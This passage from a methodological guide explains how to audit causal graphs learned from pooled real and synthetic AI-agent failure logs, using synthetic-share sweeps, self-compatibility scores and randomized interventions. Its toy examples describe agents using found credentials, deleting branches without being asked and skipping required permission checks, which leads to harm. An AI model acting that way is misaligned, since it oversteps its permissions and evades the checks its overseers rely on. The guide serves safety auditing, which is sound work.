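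In the closest tests on agent data, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had models read logs and try to tell the simulated ones from the real ones. Applying this approach to the variables of a causal graph is an inference from those tests.

### 5. Change the generator and the synthetic share

The auditor next relearns the graph with different proportions of synthetic runs. In the earlier example, using a found credential (A) and deleting a branch without being asked (B) are independent within each source, and each occurs in 10% of real runs and 90% of synthetic ones. The mixing formula gives these values when the table doesn't record the source:

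| Synthetic share | Rate of A and of B | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A link that rises and falls like this comes from mixing real and generated runs. A link that the generator builds into its own runs is absent when 0% of the runs are generated but remains when 100% are. Only a link present at 0% is supported by the real runs alone, and a filter may have created even that link.

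The 0% row, which contains only real runs, is usually the hardest to measure. With 52 real runs, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.27, so the audit could easily miss a modest real link. The false link is much easier to detect, since adding just 17 synthetic runs to the 52 real ones brings the expected test statistic to about 22. The auditor should keep the total number of runs constant when varying the synthetic share, because adding runs can by itself make an edge detectable.

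The test is also useful when the source column is present. Mooij and colleagues say that, under reasonable assumptions, the conclusions then don't depend on the relative sizes of the datasets. If an arrow still appears or disappears as those sizes change, the generator may contain an unrecorded difference, such as two prompts that produce different kinds of misbehaviour.

The closest test on agent data is Xu and Gao's reweighting of the AFTraj benchmark. A classifier that reads a model's internal states ranked above DeepSeek V4 Pro only if injected failures made up more than 63.0% of the test set. The actual share was 66.3%, so a slightly lower share would have reversed the ranking. Xu and Gao tested the ranking of methods but didn't learn a causal graph.

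Changing the generator can expose artifacts that changing the share of generated data does not. For generators that fill in a table column by column, reordering the columns is an easy first check. Tugnoli and colleagues compared the original order, a causes-first order and an effects-first order. A causal arrow that depends on the column order is suspect. For simulated agents, the auditor could use a different model to play the users, or an environment that another team built.

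A causal arrow can remain after all these changes and still be an artifact that every generator shares. For example, if the agent becomes suspicious during long runs in every simulator, long contexts may appear to reduce skipped checks in all of them. Two simulators that share a language model or a filter therefore provide little more evidence than one.

### 6. Test the algorithm for self-compatibility

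An algorithm that has found the right causal graph should give consistent answers when it is run on only some of the variables. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test that doesn't require knowing the true graph. The test is similar to cross-validation, except that it leaves out columns of the data instead of rows.

They illustrate it with the PC algorithm, and a similar case can arise in an audit. Suppose an agent skips its check in 4% of runs with short contexts, 12% with medium ones and 20% with long ones. Research tasks always have medium contexts, while coding tasks are half short and half long, so both have a 12% skip rate. Tool errors also cause skipping and are independent of context length.

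When PC analyzes context length, skipping and tool errors, it finds that length and errors are independent and draws length → skipping ← errors. When it analyzes context length, skipping and task type, it finds that task type and skipping are independent and draws skipping → length ← task type. Shortening the context would prevent skipped checks according to the first graph, but would have no effect on them according to the second. More data wouldn't remove this contradiction, because the skip rates for the two task types are exactly equal, which violates faithfulness. Comparing the graphs reveals that something is wrong.

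Faller and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's assumptions hold for every subset of variables it sees, its outputs on those subsets will almost certainly agree once there are enough data. A disagreement therefore means an assumption is false or the sample is too small. They define agreement between the output graphs in two ways. Graphs are interventionally compatible if a single causal model could produce all the effects they imply. They are graphically compatible if hiding variables in a single larger graph could produce each of them.

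To hide variables correctly, one has to preserve their influence. If S is hidden in L → S → H, the smaller graph has an arrow L → H. If a hidden variable causes two visible ones, a double-headed arrow connects them. Let $\mathcal{A}(X)$ be the algorithm's graph for all the variables, $\mathcal{A}(X_{S_i})$ its graph for subset $S_i$, and $L(\mathcal{A}(X), S_i)$ the full graph with everything outside that subset hidden. The graphical incompatibility score for k subsets is

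$$\kappa^G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{SHD}\big(L(\mathcal{A}(X), S_i),\, \mathcal{A}(X_{S_i})\big),$$

where SHD is the structural Hamming distance. A score of zero means that every smaller graph matches the full one. Another score counts contradictory estimates of effects, but it works only for linear models.

In the main experiment, Faller and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 1,000 samples each and drew 40 random subsets of five variables from the ten observed ones. They used RCD (Repetitive Causal Discovery), an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. The score for contradictory effects had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of errors in the full graph, after adjustment for the number of arrows in the true graph. When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, the chosen setting was at least as good as the other in 72% of datasets, so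 the score is useful but far from a guarantee.

For PC, the graphical score is better because the other score showed no correlation with the number of errors. PC's results can also contradict each other without indicating a problem, because leaving out a variable may hide a common cause, and PC assumes there are no hidden common causes.

A perfect score of zero is even less conclusive. In the balanced toy table, the filter creates a false edge between L and E. With unlimited data, PC would return an undirected triangle joining L, E and S, plus an undirected edge between S and H. If the auditor leaves out any one variable, the smaller graph agrees with the full one, so the score is zero. Yet the edge between L and E is false, and PC has recovered no arrow directions. The score misses these errors because the filtered data fit another causal graph perfectly.

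An algorithm can also avoid contradictions by producing a vague graph. One of the paper's examples connects every pair of variables with an arrow, in an order fixed by a simple rule, and adds a possible hidden common cause for each pair. The auditor can't estimate any effect from such a graph, so no data can contradict it. The auditor should therefore report a graph's score together with the number of definite arrow directions it contains.

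Faller and colleagues say their approach can only falsify, and they give no threshold for a good enough score. A failure is evidence that the algorithm is unreliable on these data, not that a particular graph is wrong. Even if the full graph were correct, a contradiction on a subset would show that the algorithm had reached it using false assumptions or too little data.

Schkoda and Faller (2024) propose a related test in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*. The algorithm learns one graph without X and another without Y, and the auditor uses both to predict how Y varies with X. In the toy audit, if harm depends on context length only through skipping, the other rates predict harm in 5.2% of long-context runs and 2.5% of short-context runs, which matches the data. In simulations, larger prediction errors tended to accompany less accurate graphs. Neither paper used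 agent logs.

### 7. Intervene on the arrows that matter

The auditor should now test the arrows that would justify changing the agent, starting in the simulator. To test L → S, the auditor should shorten the context in a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare how often the agent skips its check between the two halves. An estimated effect close to zero, with a narrow interval, counts against the arrow, but a wide interval is inconclusive. The experiment measures the total effect of L on S, so it can't by itself show that the arrow is direct.

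If the effect appears in the simulator, the auditor repeats the experiment on real runs that were not used to learn the graph. The toy agent skips its check in 22% of long-context runs and 8% of short ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 100 long-context runs in each group. Only 30% of real runs are long, so the auditor has to wait for roughly 650 runs to get enough.

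Testing S → H takes longer. Making the agent skip checks on a live system would be irresponsible, but the auditor can enforce the check in a random half of runs. If this lowers the rate of harm from 3.3% to 1%, the experiment needs about 610 runs per group. If both rates were ten times lower, it would need about 6,300.

The results of these experiments apply only to the agent version and tasks tested. Side effects can also make the results misleading. For example, shortening the context may remove an old instruction, so the auditor should try more than one way of shortening it. Replay methods and CAMO have tested interventions on simulated agents, but no published study appears to have used a randomized experiment on real runs to confirm an arrow from a graph of simulated language-model failures.

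### What the auditor may claim

| Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| An arrow in a graph learned from pooled runs | A hypothesis to test |
| The arrow also survives checks 1 to 6 | A hypothesis that the known artifacts and tested shortcuts don't explain |
| Changing the cause changes the effect in one simulator | A cause in that simulator |
| The effect recurs in simulators with different users, tools and software | A cause under the tested conditions, and a good candidate for a real experiment |
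| A randomized change has the predicted effect in new real runs | A cause in deployment, for that version and mix of tasks |

The checks on existing tables require little computing. All of the self-compatibility experiments ran in less than a day on ordinary computers, and Xu and Gao's whole audit of three benchmarks took about 20 GPU-hours, plus calls to commercial models. Switching off a mechanism and changing the generator require new simulated runs, often thousands. A programmed stand-in keeps the computing manageable unless the simulator itself relies on a language model. Experiments on real runs take the longest, mainly because the auditor has to wait for enough of them.

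Some failures are so rare that an auditor will never have enough real examples. Anthropic's transcript search found only seven severe runs, and no deployment experiment can measure an effect on events that rare. In such cases, the auditor should report the numbers of real and generated failures separately, the strongest claim the evidence supports, and how many real runs a stronger claim would require. If a check had too little data to find a problem, the auditor should report it as "undetermined", not as a pass.

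A few real failures can still refute a claim. The repaired toy table makes the permission check appear to prevent harm every time, but in the unedited data the agent made the check in 26% of harmful runs. With seven real harmful runs, there is an 88% chance that the agent made the check in at least one, which would contradict the repaired table. The auditor should therefore read every real failure in full.

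Developers can add some safeguards without a causal graph. The agent's instructions already require the permission check, so developers can enforce it in software before they know why the agent skips it. The report should present this safeguard as a precaution, not as evidence that long contexts cause the agent to skip its checks.
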